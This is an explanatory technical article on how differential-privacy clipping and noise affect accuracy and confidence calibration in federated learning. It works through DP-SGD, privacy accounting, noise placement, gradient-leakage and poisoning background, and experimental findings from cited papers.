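# How differential privacy noise affects model confidence and accuracy in federated training

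## What noise is added in federated training, and where?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each participant, or client, such as a phone, a hospital or a bank, works out from its own records how the model should change, and a central server combines the changes. These changes can still expose the records behind them, so engineers limit how much any record or client can contribute and add enough random noise to satisfy a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. The noise usually makes the model less accurate, and it also shifts the probabilities the model attaches to its answers. Malicious clients who corrupt training do partly similar harm, which raises the questions of how closely the two kinds of harm resemble each other and whether the noise weakens such attacks or hides them.

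### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named the method and supplied its standard algorithm, federated averaging. Training runs in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks a random group of clients and sends each of them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (weights). Each client improves the model on its own data by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient, meaning the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the model's error fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way. A client with 600 examples that works in batches of 50 and goes through its data 20 times takes 240 such steps before it reports back. It then sends its update $\Delta_k$, the difference between the weights it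 ended with and the weights it received. The server averages the updates, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples, and adds the average to the model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the model at round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of examples on client $k$, and $n$ is the total across all clients in the round. In a simpler variant, each client sends a single gradient computed over its data.

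Averaging works because all clients in a round start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues found that the average of two digit-recognition models performed better than either model when both had started from the same weights, but worse than either when they had started from different random weights.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides federated systems into cross-device and cross-silo. A cross-device system, such as the one behind Google's Gboard keyboard, draws on a million to ten billion phones, selects 50 to 5,000 of them per round and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds. A cross-silo system joins 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals training a shared model for medical images. Privacy is much easier to protect in a cross-device system because one phone can be hidden among thousands, while a hospital may be one of only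 five.

### What an update reveals

Even when the data stays on the client, the gradient the client sends can reveal it. McMahan and colleagues noted that if a model's input is a list of the words a user has typed, the gradient can be non-zero at exactly those words. A similar leak affects networks whose first layer is fully connected, where each unit multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant (the bias) and passes on the result if it is positive. For a single record $x$ that activates the unit, the gradient for the unit's weights is $x$ times an error signal, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal alone, so dividing the first by the second gives $x$. For example, if the record is (3, 5) and the error signal is 0.2, the client sends (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2, and anyone who sees these numbers can compute the record.

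When a batch contains many records, the division yields only a weighted mixture of them. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *No More Guessing* how a malicious server can recover individual records from this mixture. The server chooses the weights it sends out so that each unit responds to one region of the possible inputs. It then narrows the regions until one holds a single record, which it confirms with an algebraic test. On tables of numerical data, the attack recovered exact records from large batches, along with the values the model was learning to predict.

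Even a server that follows the protocol can try to reconstruct clients' training data from the gradients it receives. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) introduced an attack that starts with random noise and adjusts it until its gradient matches the one the client sent. The recovered images were almost identical to the originals. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks that only establish whether a given record was used in training, which is already a breach if the model predicts cancer and the records belong to patients. The attacker can be the server, another client or an eavesdropper.

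Researchers disagree about how much of this threatens real systems. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested a strengthened version of the gradient-matching attack on modern image classifiers and object detectors. They found reconstruction improbable in up-to-date configurations, even when the client trained on one image at a time. Their result does not cover servers that tamper with the model, attackers who already have a generative model of similar data, or data other than images. They also describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The project stopped after the privacy regulator concluded that the shared weights might expose patients.

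### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) avoids the need to guess which attack will work. It limits how much the output of a computation can depend on any one contributor, whoever looks at the output and whatever else they know. In the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, brought to neural networks, a randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one contributor and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

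$$\Pr(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

Adding or removing one contributor can raise the probability of any result to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its original value, plus $\delta$. The pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. Ignoring $\delta$, if an outcome has a 10% chance without Alice's record, including her record can raise that chance to about 11% with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 27% with $\varepsilon = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 8$ the factor is nearly 3,000, so the bound for this outcome exceeds 100% and has no effect, although a one-in-a-million outcome still could not rise above about 0.3%.

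The second number, $\delta$, allows for a small probability that the limit fails. Abadi and colleagues want $\delta$ to be smaller than $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of records, because a procedure that published one record at random would satisfy the definition with $\delta = 1/N$.

The guarantee also covers anything computed from a private output without going back to the data.

### One step of DP-SGD

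DP-SGD, the algorithm by Abadi and colleagues, controls the influence of each record at every step of training. They rejected adding noise only to the finished model because nobody has a tight bound on how much a trained network depends on a single record, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model. Each step of DP-SGD has four parts.

1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ separately for each example $i$ in the batch.
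2. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a fixed bound $C$, shrink it to length $C$ and keep its direction; otherwise leave it alone.
3. Add up the clipped gradients $\bar g_i$, and add to every coordinate of the sum a random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma C$.
4. Divide by the batch size $B$ and take an ordinary step of size $\eta$ with the result.

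$$\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right), \qquad \tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i + z\right), \quad z \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\tilde g$$

Suppose $C = 1$, $\sigma = 1$ and the batch holds two examples with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first has length 5, so it is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8), while the second has length 0.5 and is left unchanged. Their sum is (0.9, 1.2). If the random noise is (−0.5, 0.2), the noisy sum is (0.4, 1.4) and its average over the two examples is (0.2, 0.7). The model then takes a small step in the opposite direction, along (−0.2, −0.7). The recipe has not changed in ten years, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which is about proving that private training ran as promised, gives the same step with the same two parameters.

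The noise multiplier $\sigma$ sets the strength of the privacy. Changing the clipping bound $C$ does not affect it, because the noise grows in proportion to $C$. After clipping, one example can shift the sum by at most $C$, so noise of standard deviation $\sigma C$ is always $\sigma$ times as large as the largest possible shift. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) gives the same reason for making the noise proportional to the clipping bound.

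Each example's gradient has to be clipped before the gradients are summed. Engineers who clip gradients for stability usually clip the average, but one extreme example could still change that average a lot, and hiding its influence would take far more noise.

### Protecting a whole client

DP-SGD as just described gives sample-level privacy, in which the two datasets in the definition differ by one training record. This gives weak protection to someone who contributes thousands of records. A person may type the same password or name many times, and hiding each occurrence separately does not hide the repetition. A sample-level guarantee also covers groups of records, but $\varepsilon$ grows roughly in proportion to group size, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per record becomes 100 for a person with a thousand records. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and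 colleagues (2017) judged this increase too large for keyboard data and instead used client-level privacy, also called user-level privacy, in which the two datasets differ by everything one client holds.

The algorithm changes in one place. Each client trains as in federated averaging, and then clips its entire update to length $C$, however many local steps went into it. The server never handles single gradients. If each of $K$ clients joins a round independently with probability $q$, and all clients count equally, then

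$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{qK}\left(\sum_k \bar\Delta_k + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

where $\bar\Delta_k$ is the clipped update. The divisor is the expected number of participants, which one client's presence cannot alter. McMahan and Ramage's group described the choice of $C$ as a compromise: a low bound distorts many updates, while a high one demands more noise. Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, proposed a client-level method within months of this one, also with a trusted party doing the averaging.

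### How the budget adds up

Each training step uses the data, so each step adds to the privacy loss. For one release of a clipped quantity, a textbook formula sets the noise multiplier at $\sigma = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$, which is about 9.7 for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Thousands of steps at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ each would add up to far too much privacy loss, but two things keep the total manageable.

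Random sampling reduces the privacy loss, because an example that enters each batch with a probability of only 1% is absent from most steps. Abadi and colleagues devised the moments accountant, which bounds the total loss more tightly than earlier methods. It tracks the distribution of the privacy loss (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities in the definition of differential privacy) and adds up its moments over the steps. For a sampling rate of 1%, $\sigma = 4$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and 10,000 steps, it gives a bound of $\varepsilon \approx 1.26$, while the best earlier general theorem gives 9.34 for the same run. The $\varepsilon$ reported for a model is thus an upper bound that depends on the method of proof, and two equally noisy models can have different reported values. With the accountant, the bound grows roughly in proportion to the sampling rate and to the square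 root of the number of steps.

McMahan and Ramage's group worked out the client-level budget for several sizes of system, with $\delta$ slightly below one over the number of clients:

| Clients in total | Expected clients per round | Noise multiplier | ε after 1 round | ε after 1,000 rounds | ε after 10,000 rounds | ε after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 8.13 |
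| 1 million | 10,000 | 1 | 1.73 | 3.06 | 8.49 | 187.01 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 1.95 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The privacy benefit of sampling depends mostly on the number of clients. With a billion clients, a million rounds add almost no privacy loss beyond that of the first. With five hospitals that all take part in every round, sampling gives no benefit. The figures also assume that each participant joins independently at random, whereas programmers often shuffle the data and split it into batches, a discrepancy that Abadi and colleagues acknowledged in their own work.

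### Who adds the noise, and whom the clients must trust

The privacy guarantee holds only against parties who see the result after noise is added. With central noise, clients send their updates unchanged, and the server adds noise once, to the sum. This protects clients from each other and from anyone who later obtains the model, but not from the server. With local noise, each client adds noise before sending its update, enough to hide its own contribution without relying on other clients' noise. Clients then don't have to trust the server, but the sum is noisier. If $n$ clients each add noise of standard deviation $\sigma C$, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation $\sqrt n$ times that of central noise, or 100 times for 10,000 clients.

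Distributed noise matches the total noise of the central approach without requiring a trusted server. Each of the $n$ clients adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma C/\sqrt n$. The variances add, so the total noise has standard deviation $\sigma C$. One client's noise is far too small to protect that client, so the server must never see an individual update. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, keeps individual updates hidden. Clients agree on random masks that cancel in the sum, and work with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit. Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 11, the limit is 100, and their masks are 40, 85 and 75, which add up to 200 and so wrap around to 0. The clients send 45, 92 and 86. Each number looks random, but the total, 223, wraps around to 23, the true sum.

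Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) built a complete system of this type in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*. Because the masks require whole numbers, they rounded the updates and drew the noise from a version of the Gaussian defined on the integers. The sum of several such draws does not follow exactly the same kind of distribution, but they proved that the difference is negligible at practical noise levels. With 16 bits per value, their system nearly matched the accuracy of central noise. Each client's privacy still depends on the noise the others add. If half of the clients drop out or dishonestly omit their share of the noise, the total noise shrinks and $\varepsilon$ rises by a factor of about 1.4.

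| Arrangement | What the server sees | What a client must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Central noise | Every update, without noise | The server, to keep updates private and to add the noise |
| Central noise after secure aggregation | The exact sum | The protocol, and the server to add the noise |
| Distributed noise | The noisy sum only | The protocol, and enough other clients to add their shares |
| Local noise | Noisy updates, one by one | Nobody else |

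Maddock, Cormode and Maple (2025) assume the second arrangement in *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration*. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes work on another compromise, summing the updates inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) relaxes local privacy by letting clients share secrets with one another, in exchange for better accuracy.

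Where noise is added and whom or what it protects are separate choices, though the literature often conflates them. Flower's *Differential Privacy*, a guide to a widely used federated-learning framework, treats central privacy as another name for user-level privacy. A hospital that runs DP-SGD on its own patients' data and sends off the result adds noise locally and gets a sample-level guarantee. A phone that clips and noises its whole update also adds noise locally, but it gets a client-level guarantee and needs far more noise. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) points out that the same algorithm with the same settings can have privacy budgets of different orders of magnitude, depending on whether one counts what the server releases or what each user sends. An $\varepsilon$ of 2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whom it protects and from whom.

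### Confidence and calibration

Most of the experiments on this subject use classifiers, which give each possible label a probability. For example, a classifier might give a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for cat and 0.1 for fox. Its true-label confidence, the probability of the correct label, is 0.3. Its top-label confidence, the probability of the label it predicts, is 0.6. The two are equal only when the model predicts the correct label, so a report that "confidence fell" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which one it refers to.

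A model has good calibration if its top-label confidence matches its record: of all the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% turn out right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ predictions into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

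$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

This example splits 100 predictions into two confidence bins. The lower bin holds 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.60. Of these, 28 are correct, so accuracy is 0.70 and the gap is 0.10. The upper bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.90. Of these, 45 are correct, so accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.13. The model is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one. Without bins, these errors would partly cancel, leaving a gap of only 0.05 between the overall confidence of 0.78 and the overall accuracy of 0.73.

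A model with a low ECE can still be inaccurate. On a task with ten equally common labels, a model that gives every label a probability of 10% has an ECE of zero but is right only 10% of the time. Accuracy and calibration can also move in opposite directions, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration in modern networks gets worse even as classification error falls. Maddock and colleagues prefer classwise ECE, a stricter version that repeats the calculation for each label's probability and averages over the labels.

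"Calibrated" has two unrelated meanings in this field. Privacy researchers call noise "calibrated" when its size fits the clipping bound and the privacy budget, but the word also describes how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Maddock and colleagues' paper uses both meanings. Noise that is calibrated in the first sense may still leave a model badly calibrated in the second, so it is clearer to call noise "scaled" and keep "calibration" for confidence.

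### Poisoning

A privacy attacker reads clients' updates, whereas in a poisoning attack a client corrupts training by sending false ones. The server has little evidence for detecting false updates because it cannot inspect the data behind them, and even a small fraction of hostile clients can damage the shared model.

In untargeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to fail in general. A simple method is to train honestly, then reverse the sign of the update and enlarge it. If nine honest clients each send +1 for some weight and the attacker sends −10, the average is −0.1, and the model moves away from what the nine have learned.

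Targeted poisoning aims to cause particular errors while leaving the rest of the model intact. In a label-flipping attack, the client relabels its pictures of the digit 7 as 1 and then trains normally. If enough clients do this, the shared model misclassifies 7s as 1s but still performs well on the other digits, so its overall accuracy gives little sign of the attack. A backdoor is a subtler variant that causes errors only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary ways of combining updates as very vulnerable to backdoors on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Defenders may replace the plain average with robust aggregation, a rule meant to limit the influence of any malicious client.

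*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* allows for malicious clients who both try to disrupt the learning and weaken honest clients' privacy by giving a curious server the secrets they share with those clients.

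## How do clipping and noise change a training step?

Clipping introduces bias, a systematic error in the average update, so the model tends to move in a somewhat wrong direction even without noise. Noise averages zero, so it doesn't change the expected step, but it adds variance, so any single step may land far from where it should.

Suppose $n$ contributors take part in a step, where a contributor is one example in DP-SGD or one client under client-level privacy. Contributor $i$ supplies a vector $g_i$, which clipping turns into $\bar g_i$, and $g$ is the plain average of the unclipped vectors. With central noise, the server uses

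$$\tilde g = g + b + \frac{z}{n}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar g_i - g, \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

where $b$ is the clipping bias. For a model with $d$ parameters, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert \tilde g - g\rVert^2 = \lVert b\rVert^2 + \frac{d\,\sigma^2 C^2}{n^2}$$

If the contributors are a random sample, sampling adds a third error term to those from clipping and noise. *Private training in quantum machine learning* (2026) uses this split and notes that larger batches shrink every term except the clipping bias. The same split holds in federated training. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning With Time-Adaptive Privacy Spending* (2025), averaging over the injected noise removes it from the expected error, leaving only the effects of clipping and uneven client selection.

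### How clipping bends the average

Clipping preserves the direction of each gradient but can change the direction of their average, because it shortens long gradients more than short ones. If two contributors have gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (5, 0.5), which points about 6° away from the first axis. Clipping at $C = 1$ gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose average, (0.5, 0.5), points 45° away. Clipping can even reverse a step. If nine examples have a gradient of −1 for some weight and a tenth has +12, the true average is +0.3, but the clipped average is −0.8.

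Clients in a federated system clip their own updates and cannot see anyone else's, so none of them can correct the change of direction that clipping causes. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) identifies this change as a separate source of training error.

The size of the distortion depends on how much the contributors disagree. Watson, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Inference and Interference*, measured disagreement by the ratio $R$ of the gradients' variance to the squared length of their average. They proved that if every gradient is at least as long as $C$, the clipped average $c$ satisfies

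$$c \cdot \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert} \ge C\left(1 - \frac{R}{2}\right)$$

The left side is the part of the clipped step that points in the right direction. In the example with two gradients, $R$ is 1, so the bound guarantees at least 0.5, and the actual value is 0.55. When $R$ is 2 or more, the bound no longer guarantees any movement in the right direction.

The gradients of different examples tend to disagree more late in training. Near a minimum of the loss they cancel, so their average approaches zero although each one may still be long. Van Dijk and Nguyen (2023) warn in *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* that a clipping bound set too low therefore keeps distorting the steps, and the model settles at some distance from the minimum. Similarly, Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues (2025) proved in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* that training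 with a fixed clipping bound converges to a neighbourhood of the best solution.

Clipping does less harm when the gradients are spread symmetrically around their average, because the distortions on opposite sides then offset each other. *Private training in quantum machine learning* describes adding a little noise to each gradient before clipping to make the spread more symmetric.

### How long the noise is

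Suppose 100 clients train a model with one million parameters, with clipping norm $C = 1$ and noise multiplier $\sigma = 1$. Under central noise, the server adds a random number with standard deviation 1 to each parameter of the summed updates. Dividing the sum by 100 reduces that standard deviation to 0.01. A random vector with $d$ independent coordinates of standard deviation $s$ has a length of about $s\sqrt d$, so the noise on the average has a length of about 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The average of the clipped updates has a length of at most 1, which it reaches only if all clients send the same update of length 1. Under local noise with the same multiplier, each client adds noise with standard deviation 1 to each parameter of its own update. Averaged over 100 clients, this noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per parameter and a length of about 100.

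| Clients | Central noise per parameter | Length of central noise | Local noise per parameter | Length of local noise | Greatest length of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 200 | 0.45 | 450 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 |

Distributed noise gives the same values as the central columns in the table. Client-level privacy suits phone networks better than groups of hospitals because, at the same noise multiplier, the noise is 200 times as long as the signal with five clients but a tenth as long as the signal with 10,000.

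Once every update exceeds the clipping bound, lowering the bound doesn't improve these ratios, because the signal and the noise shrink together. *Analyzing and Optimizing Perturbation of DP-SGD Geometrically* (Duan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the gradient (1, √3), which has length 2 and points at 60°. With $C = 2$, adding noise of (0.3, 0.15) turns it to about 55°. With $C = 1$, the gradient and the noise both halve, so the angle stays the same.

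In the central example with 100 clients, a noisy step typically points at least 84° away from the signal, nearly perpendicular to it. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) treats the ratio of noise to batch size as typically the main source of randomness in a private gradient, ahead of the choice of examples in the batch.

### Why the model still learns

The noise vector is long because it spreads over a million directions, while the average update lies along one. If the average update has length 1, the noise along its direction has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to the update and, to a first approximation, neither helps nor hinders the step.

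The noise also partly cancels over rounds. If the signal pointed the same way for $T$ rounds, its total would grow in proportion to $T$, while the length of the accumulated noise would grow only with $\sqrt T$. With central noise, both totals would be about 100 after 100 rounds, but after 10,000 rounds the signal would total 10,000 and the noise 1,000. With local noise, the signal would need 10,000 rounds to match the noise. These figures are optimistic for real training, because the gradient changes direction as the model changes.

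Extra rounds also use up privacy budget. When a fixed $\varepsilon$ covers many rounds, $\sigma$ must eventually grow in proportion to $\sqrt T$. The accumulated noise then grows as $\sqrt T \times \sqrt T = T$, as fast as the signal, so further training stops improving the signal-to-noise ratio. Cancelling noise over more rounds uses the least privacy budget in systems that sample a small fraction of a huge population, because extra rounds there add little to $\varepsilon$.

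Gradients also have a structure that noise lacks. The gradient of a network layer is a matrix that can be written as a sum of simple patterns, and a few of the strongest usually contain most of the signal. Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, applied a result from random matrix theory to this structure. In a large matrix with $m$ rows, $n$ columns and noise of standard deviation $s$ on each entry, a pattern remains detectable if its strength exceeds $s\,(mn)^{1/4}$. Suppose the million parameters form one matrix of 1,000 by 1,000. Central noise of 0.01 per entry has a total length of 10, but the threshold is only about 0.32, so a signal of length 1 concentrated in a single pattern would be detectable. Local noise of 0.1 per entry raises the threshold to 3.2, and the same signal would no longer be detectable.

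Dadsetan and Rudzicz used this property to filter each noisy gradient before updating the model. The filter does not weaken the privacy guarantee because it works only on the noisy output. It sped up private training of language models on classification and text-generation tasks.

The perpendicular noise does its damage through the size of the step. Duan and colleagues compared how far a model lies from the best solution after one step with noise and after the same step without it. Most of the terms in the difference are proportional to the noise and average to zero. The term that survives is the square of the noise:

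$$\text{expected increase in squared distance} = \eta^2\,\frac{d\,\sigma^2 C^2}{n^2}$$

In the central example this is $100\,\eta^2$, which is 1 when the step size $\eta$ is 0.1 and 0.01 when $\eta$ is 0.01. Reducing the step size tenfold therefore reduces the progress per step tenfold and the damage from noise a hundredfold.

### The limit of very small steps

Bu, Wang and Long (2021), in *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, took this reasoning to its limit. They let the step size go to zero while the number of steps grows, so that the total training time $\tau = \eta T$ stays the same. The signal's contributions still add up to about $\tau$ times the gradient. The noise adds $T$ independent pushes of standard deviation $\eta s$, which together have a standard deviation of $\eta s\sqrt T = s\sqrt{\tau\eta}$, and this goes to zero with $\eta$. For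 $s = 0.01$ and $\tau = 1$, steps of 0.01 leave an accumulated noise of 0.001 per parameter, and steps of 0.0001 leave 0.0001. In the limit, the weights follow a smooth path called a gradient flow:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i\,\nabla \ell_i, \qquad c_i = \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert\nabla \ell_i\rVert}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The noise multiplier has dropped out, but the clipping factors $c_i$ remain.

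To find out what the clipping factors do, Bu and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel (NTK). This is a table $H$ with a row and a column for every training example. The entry for examples $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of two gradients, those of the model's outputs on $i$ and on $j$ with respect to the weights. It tells how much a small step that changes the output on one example also changes the output on the other. Without clipping, the loss $L$ changes at the rate

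$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\,v\,H\,v^{\top}$$

where $v$ lists how sensitive the loss is to each output. Because $H$ is a matrix multiplied by its own transpose, $vHv^{\top}$ is a squared length and cannot be negative. This property is called positivity, and it means that the loss never rises.

Clipping replaces $H$ with $HD$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the clipping factors. When the factors differ between examples, $HD$ is generally no longer symmetric and $vHDv^{\top}$ can be negative, so the loss can increase. This happens with the ten examples whose gradients are −1 and +12. The true gradient for the weight is +0.3 but the clipped gradient is −0.8, so a small descent step using the clipped gradient raises the loss even without noise.

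Bu and colleagues proved that for common loss functions and a strictly positive $H$, a loss that converges under clipping still reaches zero, though it may not fall steadily. Some programmers clip each layer of the network separately, in which case the loss may converge to a value above zero. Clipping preserves positivity if all examples share the same clipping factor, which is the idea behind the global clipping they proposed as a remedy.

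### Real step sizes

Private training cannot reach this limit with a fixed privacy budget, because the argument holds $\sigma$ fixed while the number of steps goes to infinity, and every step uses some of the budget. With $\varepsilon$ fixed, $\sigma$ has to grow in proportion to $\sqrt T$, or equivalently $1/\sqrt\eta$ when the training time is fixed. The accumulated noise $s\sqrt{\tau\eta}$ then stays the same however small the steps are. Bu and colleagues acknowledged that noise matters at ordinary step sizes. They also noted that their analysis describes the final phase of training on the full dataset, whereas private training usually stops before it converges because the budget is limited.

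Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, supplied an analysis that keeps the noise. They modelled DP-SGD with stochastic differential equations, which describe a smooth path with random jitter. For a model whose gradients all fall below the clipping bound, the loss decays at a rate that does not depend on $\varepsilon$, but it stops falling at a floor proportional to

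$$\frac{\eta\,d\,L_c}{\mu}\left(\frac{s_b^2}{B} + \frac{C^2\sigma^2}{B^2}\right)$$

where $L_c$ is the greatest curvature of the loss, $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss falls towards its minimum, $B$ is the batch size and $s_b$ is the randomness of a single example's gradient. The first term in the bracket is ordinary sampling noise and the second is privacy noise. For a fixed number of steps, $\sigma$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the second term.

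Experiments with simple text classifiers matched the predicted pattern, and DP-SGD diverged when $\varepsilon$ was very small. The best step size for DP-SGD shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. A variant called DP-SignSGD, which uses only the sign of each noisy coordinate, can keep almost the same step size at every privacy level. With careful tuning, both methods reach similar results.

Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, derived a similar floor for a linear classifier. As training continues, every term in their bound on the loss disappears except $\eta d\sigma^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $d$ is the number of parameters and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. In their example, $\eta = 0.1$, $d = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, so this term is about 0.06. They do not present the bound as tight.

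### Clipping alone, noise alone, and both

In theory, both clipping and noise can do harm, and researchers can compare their effects by switching off one at a time. Watson and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared ordinary SGD with a version that only clipped gradients ($C = 1$) and a version that only added noise ($\sigma = 2.4$). Together these settings correspond to DP-SGD with $\varepsilon = 1$. Noise alone reached the same final test accuracy as ordinary SGD. Clipping alone slowed training markedly once gradients had grown after the first few epochs (passes through the data). DP-SGD, which uses both, did worst.

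Their explanation is that clipping and noise interfere. When noise pushes a model off course, the loss becomes steeper and the next gradients are longer. An unclipped model then makes a large correction, but clipping limits its size. A test of five steps on one batch gave the same ranking, with clipping and noise each reducing the improvement in the loss and the combination reducing it far more. When the test started from a partly trained model, gradients ended up longer with clipping, noise or both than under SGD, and longest in the two versions with clipping.

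The harm continues throughout training. Watson and colleagues switched between SGD and DP-SGD partway through, and the method used in the later phase determined the final loss. Models that had trained well with SGD got worse after the switch to DP-SGD. When the researchers moved a trained model in 100 random directions, the loss rose quickly in all of them, which may explain why noise makes it hard for a model to stay at a minimum.

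Watson and colleagues used the same step-size setting for every version in the ablation. Clipping also shortens steps, so some of the slowdown may reflect steps that were too small. Developers can use the result to see where the difficulty comes from, but they cannot adopt the better-performing version, because noise without clipping gives no privacy guarantee.

Later work qualifies the finding that noise alone is harmless. Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD*, found that training with noise but no clipping still loses accuracy when batches are very large. Dadsetan and Rudzicz fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive. They compared clipping alone with clipping plus noise at three clipping bounds and under an automatic clipping rule. In all four settings, the noisy runs had a higher validation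 loss at every checkpoint from step 50 to step 400. The gap was widest at step 50 or 100 and then narrowed, and at $C = 10$ the final losses were similar. Noise clearly slowed these runs, but Dadsetan and Rudzicz do not conclude that it is the main cause of the accuracy lost by the end.

The harm from clipping depends on the bound. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) describes how engineers working on the SwiftKey keyboard tested a range of clipping bounds without noise. The loss got worse only when the bound fell below about 0.001, and raising it above 0.1 brought little gain. Tuning the bound without noise can be misleading, though. In *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image models and found that stronger privacy could call for a larger clipping bound. Under stronger privacy, the model learned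 less well and its gradients became longer, so a small bound discarded more of the signal. If the gradients had stayed the same, more noise would have favoured a smaller bound, because the noise variance grows with $C^2$. The finding supports, in a different setting, Watson and colleagues' account of interference, in which noise makes clipping more harmful.

The experiments in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) also fit this account. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 25 epochs, first without clipping or noise and then with both, at noise multipliers too low for a meaningful privacy guarantee. The noise lengths below are in multiples of the clipping bound, calculated as before but for 11 million parameters.

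| Batch size | Noise multiplier | Approximate noise length | Accuracy without clipping or noise | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 7.5 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 2.1 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

The gap shrinks from 39 points to 18 and then 6 as the noise gets smaller. Since larger batches do not reduce clipping bias, the trend suggests that noise causes much of the accuracy loss at small batch sizes. The evidence is indirect. Ertan and van Dijk did not test clipping alone, and they tuned the other settings for training without privacy. At the largest batch size, even the ordinary model had learned much less, so it had less accuracy to lose.

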